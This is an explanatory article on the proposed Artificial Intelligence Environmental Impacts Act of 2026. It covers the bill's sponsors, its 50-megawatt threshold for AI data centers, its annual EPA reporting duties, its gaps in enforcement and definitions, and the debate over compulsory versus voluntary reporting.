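# The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026: compulsory environmental reporting for large AI data centers

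## The bill and the industry it covers

The *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* is a bill before the US Congress that would require companies running large AI data centers to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Nanette Barragán of California, both Democrats, introduced it in the House on June 8, 2026. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the Senate version on June 9. Neither chamber has passed the bill.

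The reporting duty would apply to any site, or group of connected sites, that trains or runs AI and has a power capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts (MW). Operators would have to report their energy and water use, pollution, discarded hardware, noise and light, and the EPA would publish the reports without confidential business information. The bill would not limit any of these impacts, and its sponsors present it as a way to gather information. Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that communities already feel the effects of AI construction on their air, water and energy costs, yet "no comprehensive federal study or reporting requirement" exists to assess them. Nine organizations endorsed the bill at its introduction. Most are environmental groups, such as the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Southern Environmental Law Center, but one, Public Citizen, is a consumer group.

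Markey's office described the June introduction as a reintroduction because the senator had introduced a bill with nearly the same name in February 2024. The 2024 bill would have set up a voluntary reporting system, whereas the new one would require companies to report, according to *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), an article in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast. The article appeared on November 27, shortly before a Washington conference where Barragán and Markey were due to speak, and the renewed attention explains why some accounts date the bill to November.

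### Sponsors and progress

According to the House record, Beyer introduced the House version, H.R. 9183, for himself and Barragán. It was referred to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology and the Committee on Energy and Commerce, each of which is to consider the provisions within its jurisdiction for a period set by the Speaker. The Science Committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would convene a group to work out how to measure AI's impacts. Energy and Commerce, on which Barragán sits, handles much of the EPA's work. Beyer co-chairs the House Artificial Intelligence Caucus and represents part of Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

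More House members cosponsored the bill in June and July. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, a page on a bill-tracking service, shows Alma Adams of North Carolina, Adriano Espaillat of New York, Mike Levin of California and Mike Quigley of Illinois joining on June 15. The Congressional Record (2026), the official account of proceedings, adds Jasmine Crockett of Texas on July 9 and Jared Huffman of California on July 21. Counting Barragán, the bill had at least seven cosponsors by late July, all of them Democrats.

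The US Congress's Senate record shows that Markey introduced the companion bill, S. 4727, with Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, Ron Wyden of Oregon, Cory Booker of New Jersey and Peter Welch of Vermont. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Environment and Public Works, of which Markey is a member. In late June, the listing *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act* from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science-policy news service, showed no Republican cosponsors and no action after introduction.

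After referral, a committee can hold hearings on a bill, amend it and send it to the full chamber, but most bills get no action. This one has little time left, because the 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under a new number and gather cosponsors again. Democrats will control the House in the new Congress, which is why Broadband Breakfast called compulsory reporting "a live question" for the Energy and Commerce Committee.

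### What an AI data center does

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. An ordinary one stores files, hosts websites, and runs the databases and business software that banks, shops and hospitals depend on. Most of this work runs on general-purpose processors, and demand for it rises and falls with the working day.

AI data centers mainly train models and run them. In training, thousands of specialized chips process a huge collection of text, images or other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at a time until its output improves. A large training run can last weeks or months. Running a finished model is called inference, and it happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question or a software agent takes its next step. The bill covers training and inference, as well as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing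 model further for a narrower purpose.

AI data centers differ physically from ordinary ones mainly in how much power they use in a small space. A cabinet of ordinary servers typically draws around 10 kilowatts or less. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, an AI system that packs 72 processors into one cabinet, draws about 120 kilowatts. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Air alone can't easily remove that much, so operators pipe liquid directly to the chips. Training AI models also puts an unusual load on the grid. Because the chips work in step, a site can run close to full power for long stretches, then its demand can drop sharply when a job pauses.

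In practice, AI data centers are hard to distinguish from other data centers. Many large campuses run both AI and ordinary cloud services, which share buildings, cooling equipment and a grid connection.

### How much electricity 50 megawatts is

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a site uses energy. The total energy it uses is measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). One MWh is the energy used by drawing one megawatt for an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site drawing 50 MW continuously would use 50 × 8,760 = 438,000 MWh a year.

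The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, estimated that the average US household used 10,791 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2022, or a little under 11 MWh. At that rate, 438,000 MWh would supply about 40,600 homes. No data center runs at full capacity all year, because operators leave room for peaks, build capacity before customers arrive, and take equipment out of service for repair. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* assumed that data centers use half of their capacity on average. A site devoted to AI may well use more, so the table also includes an illustrative 80 percent.

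| Average load of a 50 MW site | Electricity per year | Equivalent US households |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 438,000 MWh | about 40,600 |
| 80 percent | 350,400 MWh | about 32,500 |
| 50 percent | 219,000 MWh | about 20,300 |

A site at the bill's threshold can thus draw about as much power as the homes in a small city. If a sixth of the power goes to cooling and other overheads, 50 MW could run about 350 of the Nvidia cabinets described above, or some 25,000 processors. The threshold depends on capacity or peak load rather than on energy used over the year, so a half-empty site with 60 MW of capacity would have to report, while a busy 45 MW site would not.

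The comparison with households is imperfect because a data center draws its power at a single point, day and night, and may need a new substation or transmission line before it can open. Twenty thousand homes spread their demand across a network of local lines, and most use little power at night.

The Berkeley researchers estimated that US data centers of every kind used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours, so that is about as much as 400 sites of 50 MW would use running at full power all year. Servers with AI chips used only about 40 TWh of the total, up from less than 2 TWh in 2017. The bill's findings, the section in which Congress would set out its reasons for acting, cite the Department of Energy, which reports that data-center demand tripled over the last decade and expects it to double or triple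 again by 2028. Worldwide data-center use has grown since 2024, when the International Energy Agency put it at about 415 TWh, or 1.5 percent of all electricity. The United States accounted for about 45 percent of that data-center use.

### Effects on air, water and neighbors

The pollution from this electricity depends on how it is generated. A site that draws on hydroelectric or nuclear power causes far lower emissions than an identical one whose demand keeps a coal plant open. Data centers can also raise what other customers pay for electricity if utilities spread the cost of new plants and lines across all customers. The bill's findings cite the EIA as reporting that household electricity prices rose by as much as 13 percent nationwide during 2025. That figure covers increases from every cause, and the findings do not estimate how much came from data centers.

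Many sites also make power themselves. Almost all keep diesel generators for blackouts and must test-run them from time to time. A growing number have installed gas turbines as their main supply, often because a grid connection would take years. Both give off nitrogen oxides and fine particles at the site, which may be close to homes. These pollutants aggravate asthma and heart and lung disease.

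The best-known estimates of this pollution's cost cover generators and distant power plants together. In *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, cited a study that put the public-health costs of data-center air pollution at $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion a year by 2028. Under the study's high-growth scenario, the pollution could contribute to about 1,300 premature deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. These projections cover the whole industry, including data centers that do no AI work, and the group cites them as part of a campaign against weaker pollution rules. It argues that the real toll could be higher because the study does not account for current federal rollbacks. It also says the burden is not inevitable, since much depends on how operators power their sites and which safeguards they must follow.

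Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which then leaves the local supply instead of returning to the river or the sewer. The bill's findings cite a Department of Energy projection that hyperscale facilities, the very large data centers typical of the biggest technology companies, will consume 16 billion to 33 billion gallons a year by 2028. That is 44 million to 90 million gallons a day, or the use of roughly 150,000 to 300,000 households by the EPA's rule of thumb of 300 gallons a day for a family. This is modest for a country the size of the United States, but it can strain local supplies because cooling needs peak in hot weather, when dry regions have the least water to spare. Operators can avoid most evaporation with closed or air-cooled systems, but these generally use more electricity, so saving water can increase pollution from power plants. Power plants also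 consume water, often in a different river basin from the data center they supply. Water discharged from a data center may carry heat and the chemicals that operators add to stop bacteria growing in the pipes.

AI hardware affects the environment even before it is used, because making chips takes mined metals, large amounts of energy and very pure water. Operators may replace their AI processors after only a few years as better ones appear. Some of the old equipment is reused, and the rest adds to electronic waste, which can release lead and other toxic substances if recyclers handle it badly. The bill's findings include a warning that AI will probably make this problem worse, but no estimate of how much.

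The same findings also include possible environmental benefits. AI can help run buildings and power grids more efficiently and speed the search for new materials. But it can also help companies extract more oil and gas, and a cheaper or more efficient service may attract so much extra use that the saving disappears, which economists call a rebound effect. A meter at a data center does not measure these effects because they occur wherever people use the software.

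Noise and light affect the smallest area, but they are among the first things neighbors notice. Cooling fans and chillers hum constantly, gas turbines add to the noise at sites that generate their own power, and backup generators are loud when they run. Security lighting can brighten the night sky over land that was farmland a year or two earlier.

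## What the bill would require, clause by clause

The bill defines an AI data center, orders a federal study, sets up a group to work on measurement, requires annual reporting and calls for a later report to Congress. The House and Senate versions agree on all of these provisions. Congress's record of the House bill, H.R. 9183, shows a long title identical to the Senate bill's. Broadband Breakfast quotes the same threshold from the House text, and its account of the penalty matches the Senate clause. The summary of H.R. 9183 on the tracking service PRIA lists the same forecast periods and required members of the measurement group.

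### Which sites count as AI data centers

The Senate text defines an AI data center as a facility or group of facilities that meets three conditions. It must occupy a single site or sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected". Its "maximum rated power capacity or total peak power load" must exceed 50 MW. It must house and operate equipment for training, fine-tuning or running AI, or for its "deployment at scale".

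A 45 MW site seems to fall outside this definition, but that depends on what the 45 MW measures. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) explain in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that people in the industry use "power capacity" for both the computing load a site can serve and the size of the grid connection it has requested, which can differ widely. The research group Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the computing capacity of large AI sites. A site with 45 MW of computing equipment would then need 54 to 67.5 MW in total, which is above the threshold. If the EPA counted the whole facility, as the words "total peak power load" suggest, between about 33 and 42 MW of computing equipment would be enough to require reporting.

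Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around 50 percent of their grid connection capacity on average, because operators need spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. A site that never draws more than 45 MW might therefore hold a 60 MW connection. The bill requires a site to report if either of its two measures exceeds 50 MW, so this site would have to report if its connection counts as "rated power capacity", a phrase the bill does not define.

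A company that runs two adjacent 30 MW buildings would have to report on them, because together they have 60 MW. The third condition applies to the group as a whole, so only one building needs to do AI work. An operator therefore could not avoid reporting by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

The result is less clear if two unrelated companies run the buildings. The bill does not require common ownership or control, so the buildings could still count as a single AI data center even though neither company operates all of it. Federal air-permit rules, by contrast, combine neighboring facilities only where the same company controls them. The phrase "otherwise connected" is also unclear, since it could refer to a private road, a shared substation or a fiber-optic cable. In a dense cluster such as Northern Virginia's, a broad reading could bring in many small buildings.

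Mixed-use sites are the hardest to classify. Suppose a company runs a 120 MW building and rents space to forty customers, three of which run AI models. The building easily meets the first two conditions. The third sets no minimum share of AI work, so those three tenants may make the whole building an AI data center. The words "at scale" might exclude small users, but they may apply only to "deployment", not to training or inference.

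The bill also defines AI broadly, using the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Software that ranks advertisements or flags suspicious card payments would qualify, and many large cloud sites run such software. A cryptocurrency mine of any size would fall outside the bill unless it also did AI work.

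The bill also leaves unclear who would report for a rented building. The duty falls on the entity that "operates" the data center, a term the bill does not define. The landlord usually runs the power supply, cooling and generators, while the tenants own the servers and decide what to run on them. The landlord seems the more natural choice, and could read the building's electricity and water use from its own meters. But it would not normally know how much computing its tenants do or what happens to their old hardware, and nothing in the bill requires them to tell it. The drafters were aware that leasing matters, because they made it a subject of the federal study.

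### How many sites exceed 50 megawatts

Nobody appears to have published reliable figures for the number of US sites above 50 MW or their share of data-center load. *Data centers in the United States* (2026), a page from the commercial tracking service Cleanview, says that no government database of data centers exists. Cleanview builds its own from permits, zoning files, utility filings and satellite images, and on November 6, 2026, it listed 1,419 operating buildings and 555 operating campuses. Other counts are much higher, such as the 3,068 existing data centers that regional figures from the Pew Research Center add up to. Cleanview attributes such differences partly to directories that count separate rooms in one building and partly to the many small sites it leaves out.

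A campus is the closest match to the bill's "connected sites". The sites missing from Cleanview's list are mostly small, so 555 is a rough upper limit on the number of operating sites the bill could cover. The real number is probably well below that because Cleanview also tracks cryptocurrency mines and companies' private data centers. Its public totals group all campuses under 200 MW together, so they do not show how many exceed 50 MW.

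Research on individual buildings suggests that the connected-sites clause could matter as much as the 50 MW threshold. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) compiled data on 403 facilities operating between May 2024 and April 2025. Their average capacity was 39.9 MW and the median was 36 MW, including computing, cooling and other overheads. More than half would fall below the threshold if counted separately. But two neighboring facilities of median size would total 72 MW, and many of the facilities are close together, with 142 in Virginia alone.

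Counts of "hyperscale" data centers are a poor substitute for a count by capacity, because the word has no fixed meaning. Guidi and colleagues included facilities with capacities in the tens of megawatts. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* cites industry analysts who reserve the term for facilities above 100 MW. Synergy Research Group's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland* reports 580 US hyperscale data centers at the end of 2025, but it counts particular companies' sites regardless of size.

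The load is more concentrated than these counts suggest. The ten largest operating campuses on Cleanview's list have a combined capacity of 8,557 MW. Total US capacity passed 47,000 MW at the end of 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures in the trade publication Utility Dive. The ten campuses would make up about 18 percent of that, though their share of today's larger total must be lower, and not all of them mainly do AI work. The 99 large AI data centers on Epoch AI's list, some of them abroad, average about 206 MW each. A 50 MW threshold would include almost any such site, so the bill could cover a large share of AI computing while leaving out most US data centers.

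The bill would also cover more data centers as new ones are built, without any amendment. Cleanview lists 571 buildings under construction. The largest campus among them, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, is planned to have 6,500 MW of capacity when complete. Synergy lists fewer future hyperscale sites worldwide than operating ones, but the future sites have more total capacity.

### The federal study

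The bill would first require the EPA, within a year of enactment, to publish a study of the environmental and energy-related impacts of AI. The EPA would work with the Departments of Energy and the Interior, NIST, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission.

The study would cover AI hardware from the mining of raw materials through manufacturing and transport to disposal. It would also cover the development and use of AI models and the running of data centers, including their power supply, cooling, land use and discharges of hot or chemically treated water. The bill specifically mentions effects on national parks and historic places. The study would include greenhouse gas emissions from the sites, the power they buy and their suppliers.

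As part of the study, the EPA would also examine how companies' choices of model, hardware, location, cooling method and energy source affect environmental impacts. It would look at demand flexibility, meaning a site's ability to use less power when the grid is under strain, and at what happens to local water and energy supplies in extreme weather. It would also study the environmental benefits and harms of what people use AI for.

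The EPA would have to forecast changes in each subject over the next two, five and ten years. It would also have to invite written comments and hold public hearings in each of its ten regions, all before the same one-year deadline. That is a lot of work for a year, and the forecasts would be difficult even with more time. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers could use anywhere from 521 to 843 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, depending on how many AI chips companies install, how long the chips last and how heavily companies use them. The high figure is more than 60 percent above the low one, and the EPA's ten-year forecast would have to extend well beyond 2030.

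The EPA would probably finish the study before any operator had filed an annual report, so it could not use the data in those reports. The section on the study also gives the agency no power to demand data from companies. It would have to rely on published research, existing federal data and whatever operators chose to supply.

### The measurement consortium

NIST would convene a consortium to identify the measurements, methods and standards needed to report AI's impacts. Its members would come from Indian Tribes, local governments, universities, civil society and industry, with equal representation for each group. At least three members would have to represent different Tribal communities with AI data centers, and at least three would have to represent different cities or counties with them. If equal representation means equal numbers, the consortium would need at least 15 members, and industry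 would hold a fifth of the seats.

The Tribal seats might be hard to fill. The bill defines an "artificial intelligence data center" as larger than 50 MW, so three Tribal communities would each need a site of that size. It has no provision for what happens if fewer than three have one.

The consortium would aim to make reports consistent and comparable, develop or catalog open-source measuring tools where feasible, and recommend ways to reduce harm and put beneficial uses of AI into practice. It would only identify needs and give advice, and the EPA would write the reporting requirements after consulting it. This is a smaller role than Senator Markey's office implied when it described the consortium as "responsible for establishing measurement standards".

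### What operators would have to report

Every operator would send the EPA an annual report on the "full range of environmental impacts" of its AI data centers. The bill instructs the EPA to write the requirements for the report's contents, including guidelines on how to calculate and report a list of items.

Energy is the longest item on the list. Operators would report their electricity use and capacity, their mix of power sources, and how much of their electricity came from the grid, on-site generation and backup systems. Neighbors could then see how much of the power comes from nearby turbines and generators.

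Several other energy items concern efficiency. One is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overheads add 20 percent to the energy used for computing. "Performance per watt" is the amount of computing a site gets from each watt of power, and "energy reuse" covers waste heat used elsewhere, for example to warm buildings. The last is "carbon intensity per task", the emissions from one unit of AI work. The bill does not define a task, which could be a single chatbot answer or a training run lasting months. Experts also disagree about how to measure some of the other items.

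The bill covers water in a single line, which includes consumption and intensity (the amount used relative to the work done). The line does not distinguish drinking water from recycled water, or water used at the site from water used by the power plants that supply its electricity. The EPA would have to settle both points. Local air and water pollution are a separate item, and local noise and light are another.

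The electronic waste item is broader than the others because it covers the "full lifecycle" of AI models and hardware. A data center operator can count the servers it discards but has little direct knowledge of waste from the factories that made them.

The list includes carbon intensity per task but not total greenhouse gas emissions. Anyone with a site's electricity use and energy mix could estimate the total, and the EPA could require it under the final item, which lets the agency add other positive and negative impacts. The agency would need the same item, or a broad reading of "full range", to ask about effects on local electricity bills. The sponsors put great weight on these effects, but only the one-year study expressly covers energy costs.

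The bill also does not specify whether operators must give separate figures for each site. It calls for one report from each company on all of its AI data centers, but a national total would not tell a town how much water the local campus uses. The EPA could require figures for each site, and may have to, since the reporting requirements must call for enough detail to let it verify each report. Even then, the bill would not require the agency to publish those figures.

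The reports would be of limited use to communities still deciding whether to accept a data center. The definition covers a facility that "houses and operates" AI equipment, so a developer would have nothing to file for a site still in planning or under construction. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen argued in the sponsors' announcement that communities can't judge proposed data centers when developers hide the details behind non-disclosure agreements. The bill would help communities see how a company's existing sites perform if the figures are broken down by site, but it would not override those agreements or require a developer to disclose its plans.

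### Publication and enforcement

The EPA would post the reports on a public website "to the maximum extent practicable". It could withhold information covered by Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. How much the public could see would depend on what companies can successfully claim as confidential. The bill preserves the public's existing rights under that Act, so people could still request records that the EPA had not posted. The bill sets no deadline for publishing each year's reports.

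When an operator fails to comply, the EPA must "seek corrective action", which the bill does not define. The agency may impose a penalty only if the operator has not filed a report within six months of the due date. If reports were due on March 31, for example, an operator could file in August without risking a fine. An operator that filed on time but left out its water use would face only a demand for correction, and the bill would not let the EPA penalize it for ignoring that demand. Knowingly giving false information to a federal agency is already a crime under general law, but that law would not cover a report that was merely careless or incomplete.

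Senator Markey's office said the bill would fine data centers "that fail to comply", which is broader than the clause. The text sets no amount or maximum for the fines. It requires the EPA to base any penalty on how long the failure lasts and on the total size of the facilities "for which reports have not been submitted".

That phrase also implies a separate report for each facility, whereas the reporting duty requires one report from each company. If an operator with ten sites files a report that covers nine, the EPA might penalize it for not reporting the tenth, or might treat the filing as one incomplete report and seek a correction. The operator would have a reasonable argument for the second reading, because the penalty is available only if the EPA receives "no reports".

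### Deadlines, audits and money

The study is the only part of the bill with a fixed deadline. The bill sets no date for NIST to convene the consortium or for the EPA to complete the reporting requirements. The EPA's work partly depends on NIST's because the EPA must consult the consortium. It must also publish a draft and take public comments before it finishes. The bill gives no date for the first reports either, and PRIA, in its summary, interprets the duty to report as beginning once the EPA has finalized its rules. Without these deadlines, an agency with little interest in the program could delay it for years.

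The final duty has the same weakness. The EPA, the Department of Energy and NIST would jointly report to Congress on the consortium's findings and the information operators had supplied, and recommend ways to reduce AI's harms as well as environmental uses of AI whose benefits outweigh their costs. Their two-year deadline would start running only when the EPA completed the reporting requirements. Even if everything went to plan, the report to Congress might draw on only one or two rounds of annual reports.

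The bill would not require operators to hire an independent reviewer to check their figures. The EPA would receive enough detail to verify a report but would not have to verify any. As Broadband Breakfast noted, the bill authorizes no additional funds, so the agencies would have to pay for the study, the hearings and the reporting system from their existing budgets unless Congress provided money separately.

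The bill also has no clause overriding state law. States could keep or adopt their own reporting rules, and an operator might have to file under both state and federal rules. The bill does not limit any of the impacts it covers, so an operator that reported very high water use on time and in full would have complied.

### How the 2024 bill differed

The bill takes its study, consortium and final report to Congress from U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024* (2024). The largest changes are to the reporting system.

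| | 2024 bill (S. 3732 and H.R. 7197) | 2026 bill (S. 4727 and H.R. 9183) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any entity that develops or operates an AI system and chooses to take part | Every operator of an AI data center |
| Who receives the reports | NIST | EPA |
| Size threshold | None | More than 50 MW of rated capacity or peak load |
| Study deadline | Two years after enactment | One year after enactment |
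| Penalty | None | Possible if no report arrives within six months of the due date; no amount set |
| Publication | Public website, with consideration for privileged business information | Public website, except for information under Exemption 4 |
| Report to Congress | Within four years of enactment | Within two years of the EPA completing the reporting requirements |
| Senate committee | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Environment and Public Works |
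| House committees | Science, Space, and Technology; Energy and Commerce | The same two |
| Lead sponsors | Sen. Ed Markey; Rep. Anna Eshoo | Sen. Ed Markey; Rep. Don Beyer |

The newer bill is stricter but covers fewer kinds of companies. The 2024 system was open to companies that develop or operate AI, whatever the size of their facilities, while the 2026 duty applies only to operators of large data centers. A developer that trains its models on rented servers would not have to report, even though it largely determines how much energy the training uses by choosing the model's size and how long to train it. Its landlord or cloud provider would report that energy instead, probably combined with the energy used by many other customers.

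Moving the reports from NIST to the EPA probably also explains the change of Senate committee, since Environment and Public Works oversees the EPA. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024* (2024), a bill-tracking page, lists four Democratic sponsors for the 2024 House bill: Eshoo, Beyer, Dean Phillips and Mike Levin. The bill's last recorded action is a referral to an environment subcommittee on February 2, 2024, the day after its introduction. Eshoo and Phillips left Congress in January 2025, and Beyer became the lead sponsor of the new version.

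The findings have also changed. The 2024 version described AI as having "the potential to greatly increase" energy consumption, while the 2026 version presents the increase as a fact. The new findings add rising electricity prices, including a projected increase of another 25 percent in some places over five years because of data-center demand. They also list low-income, Black and Brown, Indigenous and rural communities as at greater risk, where the earlier text referred only to uneven effects across regions and communities. They omit the 2024 finding that estimates of AI's environmental impacts were "currently uncertain", although that uncertainty is one of the stronger reasons for requiring companies to report.

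## The arguments for compulsory and for voluntary reporting

The 2026 bill's supporters have publicly argued for it, but no company, trade group or federal agency appears to have opposed it by name. The data center industry has opposed similar reporting bills in several states, and many of its objections would also apply to this one. Others would be weaker here because the state bills required different information or more frequent reports.

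### The case for compulsion

Supporters mainly argue that people can't judge a data center if its details are secret. Public Citizen blamed developers' non-disclosure agreements for this secrecy. Patrice Tomcik of Moms Clean Air Force said in the announcement from Senator Markey's office that families have a right to know what is at stake "before decisions are made". Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center said that many of the communities now worried about data centers have long lived with other polluting industries and bad zoning decisions.

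Secrecy affects officials as well as residents. Non-disclosure agreements sometimes stop water utilities from telling the public how much water a data center uses, according to an American Water Works Association report cited in Willson's *States push to end secrecy over data center water use* (2025). Margaret Cook of the Houston Advanced Research Center, a nonprofit, told Willson that Texas cities don't always learn how much water a data center will use. Her organization estimates that data center growth could raise the state's water use by 3 percent by 2030, an increase the state water plan does not account for. In October 2025, a group of House Democrats, including Barragán, complained to the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, that redactions often hid a project's expected energy demand, local benefits and payment terms (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Letter on Data Centers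 and Rising Energy Bills*, 2025).

The industry replies that the people who need the information already get it. Brad Tietz, the Coalition's Midwest policy director, told the Daily Herald that developers work closely with utilities and municipalities to make sure a site will have the cooling resources it needs. That may be true in many places, but residents still can't see the figures if the utility has promised to keep them private. The 2026 bill would not fully meet Tomcik's demand, because it covers only sites already running.

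Supporters also argue that companies disclose too little when reporting is voluntary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, found some support for this in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its study of generative AI. GAO concluded that the technology uses significant energy and water but that companies are "generally not reporting details". Estimates of the technology's effects vary widely as a result. In the sponsors' announcement, Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists went further, accusing the tech industry of having "repeatedly worked to hide" the scale of the harm.

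One of the GAO's policy options was to encourage companies to share more data, though it warned that they might resist releasing information they consider proprietary. It did not call for a mandate or accuse companies of hiding anything. A defender of voluntary reporting could also point out that companies have had no agreed federal standard to follow, so their failure to report does not prove that they would ignore a good one. But the companies with the worst figures have the least reason to volunteer them, so a voluntary system could attract many participants and still miss the sites that neighbors most want to know about.

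The third argument is that Congress needs data before it can write good rules. Markey called transparency "the first step toward protecting communities". McNamara said the figures would help develop "rigorous industry requirements", and Camden Weber of the Center for Biological Diversity hoped they would lead Congress to take "aggressive action". The bill's findings state only that transparency and accurate measurements "may help mitigate" the harm.

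These hopes for later rules also give companies a reason to oppose a reporting duty, even though it would cost them little. Some environmental groups think Congress already knows enough to act. Portuondo (2026), in *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*, reported that Food & Water Watch endorsed the bill, but that its policy director, Jim Walsh, wants Congress to halt new projects first.

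Reporting could be useful even without new rules, because it would let the public check companies' existing promises. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, pressed for a compulsory federal survey of data centers' energy use. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) explains that the data would help show whether technology companies are paying their fair share of utility costs, as they have promised.

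Another Republican, Senator John Curtis of Utah, who has his own reporting bill, argues that more openness could also help the industry. He said that Americans are "rightly skeptical" when a large company tells them not to worry, and that the answer is transparency, according to KSL's *Utah senator proposes bills on data center transparency*. A supporter of the POWER Act, an Illinois data center bill, similarly told the Daily Herald that if water use is as low as companies suggest, publishing it should make people more comfortable.

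Reporting only works if people believe the figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Colorado Can Mandate Data Center Transparency* (2026) recommends independent monitoring and investigation alongside reporting, partly to earn public trust. The federal bill requires no independent check.

### Why the sponsors gave up on voluntary reporting

The sponsors do not appear to have explained publicly why they replaced the voluntary system in their 2024 bill with a compulsory one, but their statements show how their concerns changed over those two years.

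In February 2024 the bill's sponsors presented AI's environmental effects as an open question. Markey saw "a Dickensian quality" in a technology that could make the planet better or worse, and he promised clear standards and voluntary guidelines (Barnabi, *Lawmakers introduce legislation to measure, report environmental impacts of AI*, 2024). Wyden asked for accurate measurements "whether positive or negative" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Investigate, Measure Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Emma Strubell, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who supported the bill, said that researchers lacked the data they needed and standards for reporting it. Starting with willing companies made some sense while nobody had agreed on what to measure. Even then, some supporters wanted to use the figures to put pressure on companies. The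 Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) said the bill would give the public and policymakers a tool for doing so.

The GAO study that Markey and Senator Gary Peters had requested came out in April 2025. It found that companies were generally not reporting their energy and water use. Markey did not call for a mandate at the time, though this finding could have been a reason to do so. In *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025), a release from his office, he urged colleagues to pass his existing bill, whose reporting framework the release describes as voluntary.

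Over the next year Markey paid more attention to how data centers affect nearby residents and electricity bills. In July 2025 he held a roundtable on pollution, household costs and public health, which his office described in *The Data Center Next Door* (2025). He then wrote to the EPA to oppose letting large polluting facilities, including data centers, begin some construction before they had air permits. He also wrote about household electricity bills to federal energy regulators in November and to state utility regulators in March 2026. By June, when he introduced the compulsory version, he was calling data centers a "rapidly growing crisis".

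The endorsers also changed. The 2024 bill had 18 and the 2026 bill had nine, and only Public Citizen, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Center for AI and Digital Policy endorsed both. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Climate Change AI, which promotes the use of AI against climate change, endorsed only the first. Endorsers missing from the later list do not necessarily oppose a mandate. Newcomers such as GreenLatinos and the Southern Environmental Law Center focused on the communities where companies are building data centers.

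The most likely explanation for the switch is that the sponsors had become more concerned with individual data centers than with AI models. A voluntary system may work for developers who want credit for efficient models, but it does little for a town whose data center operator declines to report.

### Cost and duplication

Some of the most detailed objections to compulsory reporting come from California. In March 2026 the Data Center Coalition, the technology lobby group TechNet and several chambers of commerce opposed AB 1577, a state bill to require monthly reports on data centers' energy, water and operations. They said that no other industry in the state had to report so often, and that monthly figures would add little to long-term grid planning. They also said that the data would be difficult to collect in buildings with many tenants, and that the bill would duplicate California's energy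 forecasts and environmental reviews. They did not estimate the cost of compliance.

Democratic governors have accepted some of these arguments. Willson reported that Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier bill on data centers' water use because of its "rigid reporting requirements". Phil Murphy of New Jersey vetoed a bill on water and energy use. He recommended that the state's utility board seek the same information through a separate, slower process that would not identify individual sites.

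The federal bill requires one report a year, which avoids the complaint about monthly reports. Operators should also have most of the basic electricity and water figures from their meters and bills. But the bill also covers pollution, noise, light and electronic waste, which are harder to measure, and a landlord would still need information from its tenants. Operators might also have to report the same information twice, because the bill has no clause letting them use a report prepared for a state or another federal agency. The EPA could reduce the overlap when it writes the requirements, since it must consult the Department of Energy.

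The California groups also questioned whether a mandate would achieve anything. Energy is one of a data center's largest costs, so operators already have a strong reason to save it. The groups said data centers' electricity use rose by 6 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their computing output rose by 550 percent. Those figures end before the AI boom, and efficiency does not limit total use. Cook said a company can use less water for each unit of energy and still use far more overall "if your facility is huge".

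### Trade secrets and site security

Companies worry about what competitors could learn from the reports. The groups opposing AB 1577 said that the energy used to train a model could reveal its size, its complexity and the hardware behind it. A rival that knew roughly how efficient the chips were could estimate the amount of computing from the electricity used. The risk is greatest at a site devoted to one large training run. A yearly total for a site with many customers would reveal much less about any of them.

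Supporters of disclosure accept part of this argument. The House Democrats who wrote to the Coalition agreed that "some confidentiality is necessary" to protect business interests and competition. The federal bill allows for this through Exemption 4. But the exemption could defeat the bill's purpose if companies could use it to withhold ordinary electricity and water figures, which some developers already classify as proprietary.

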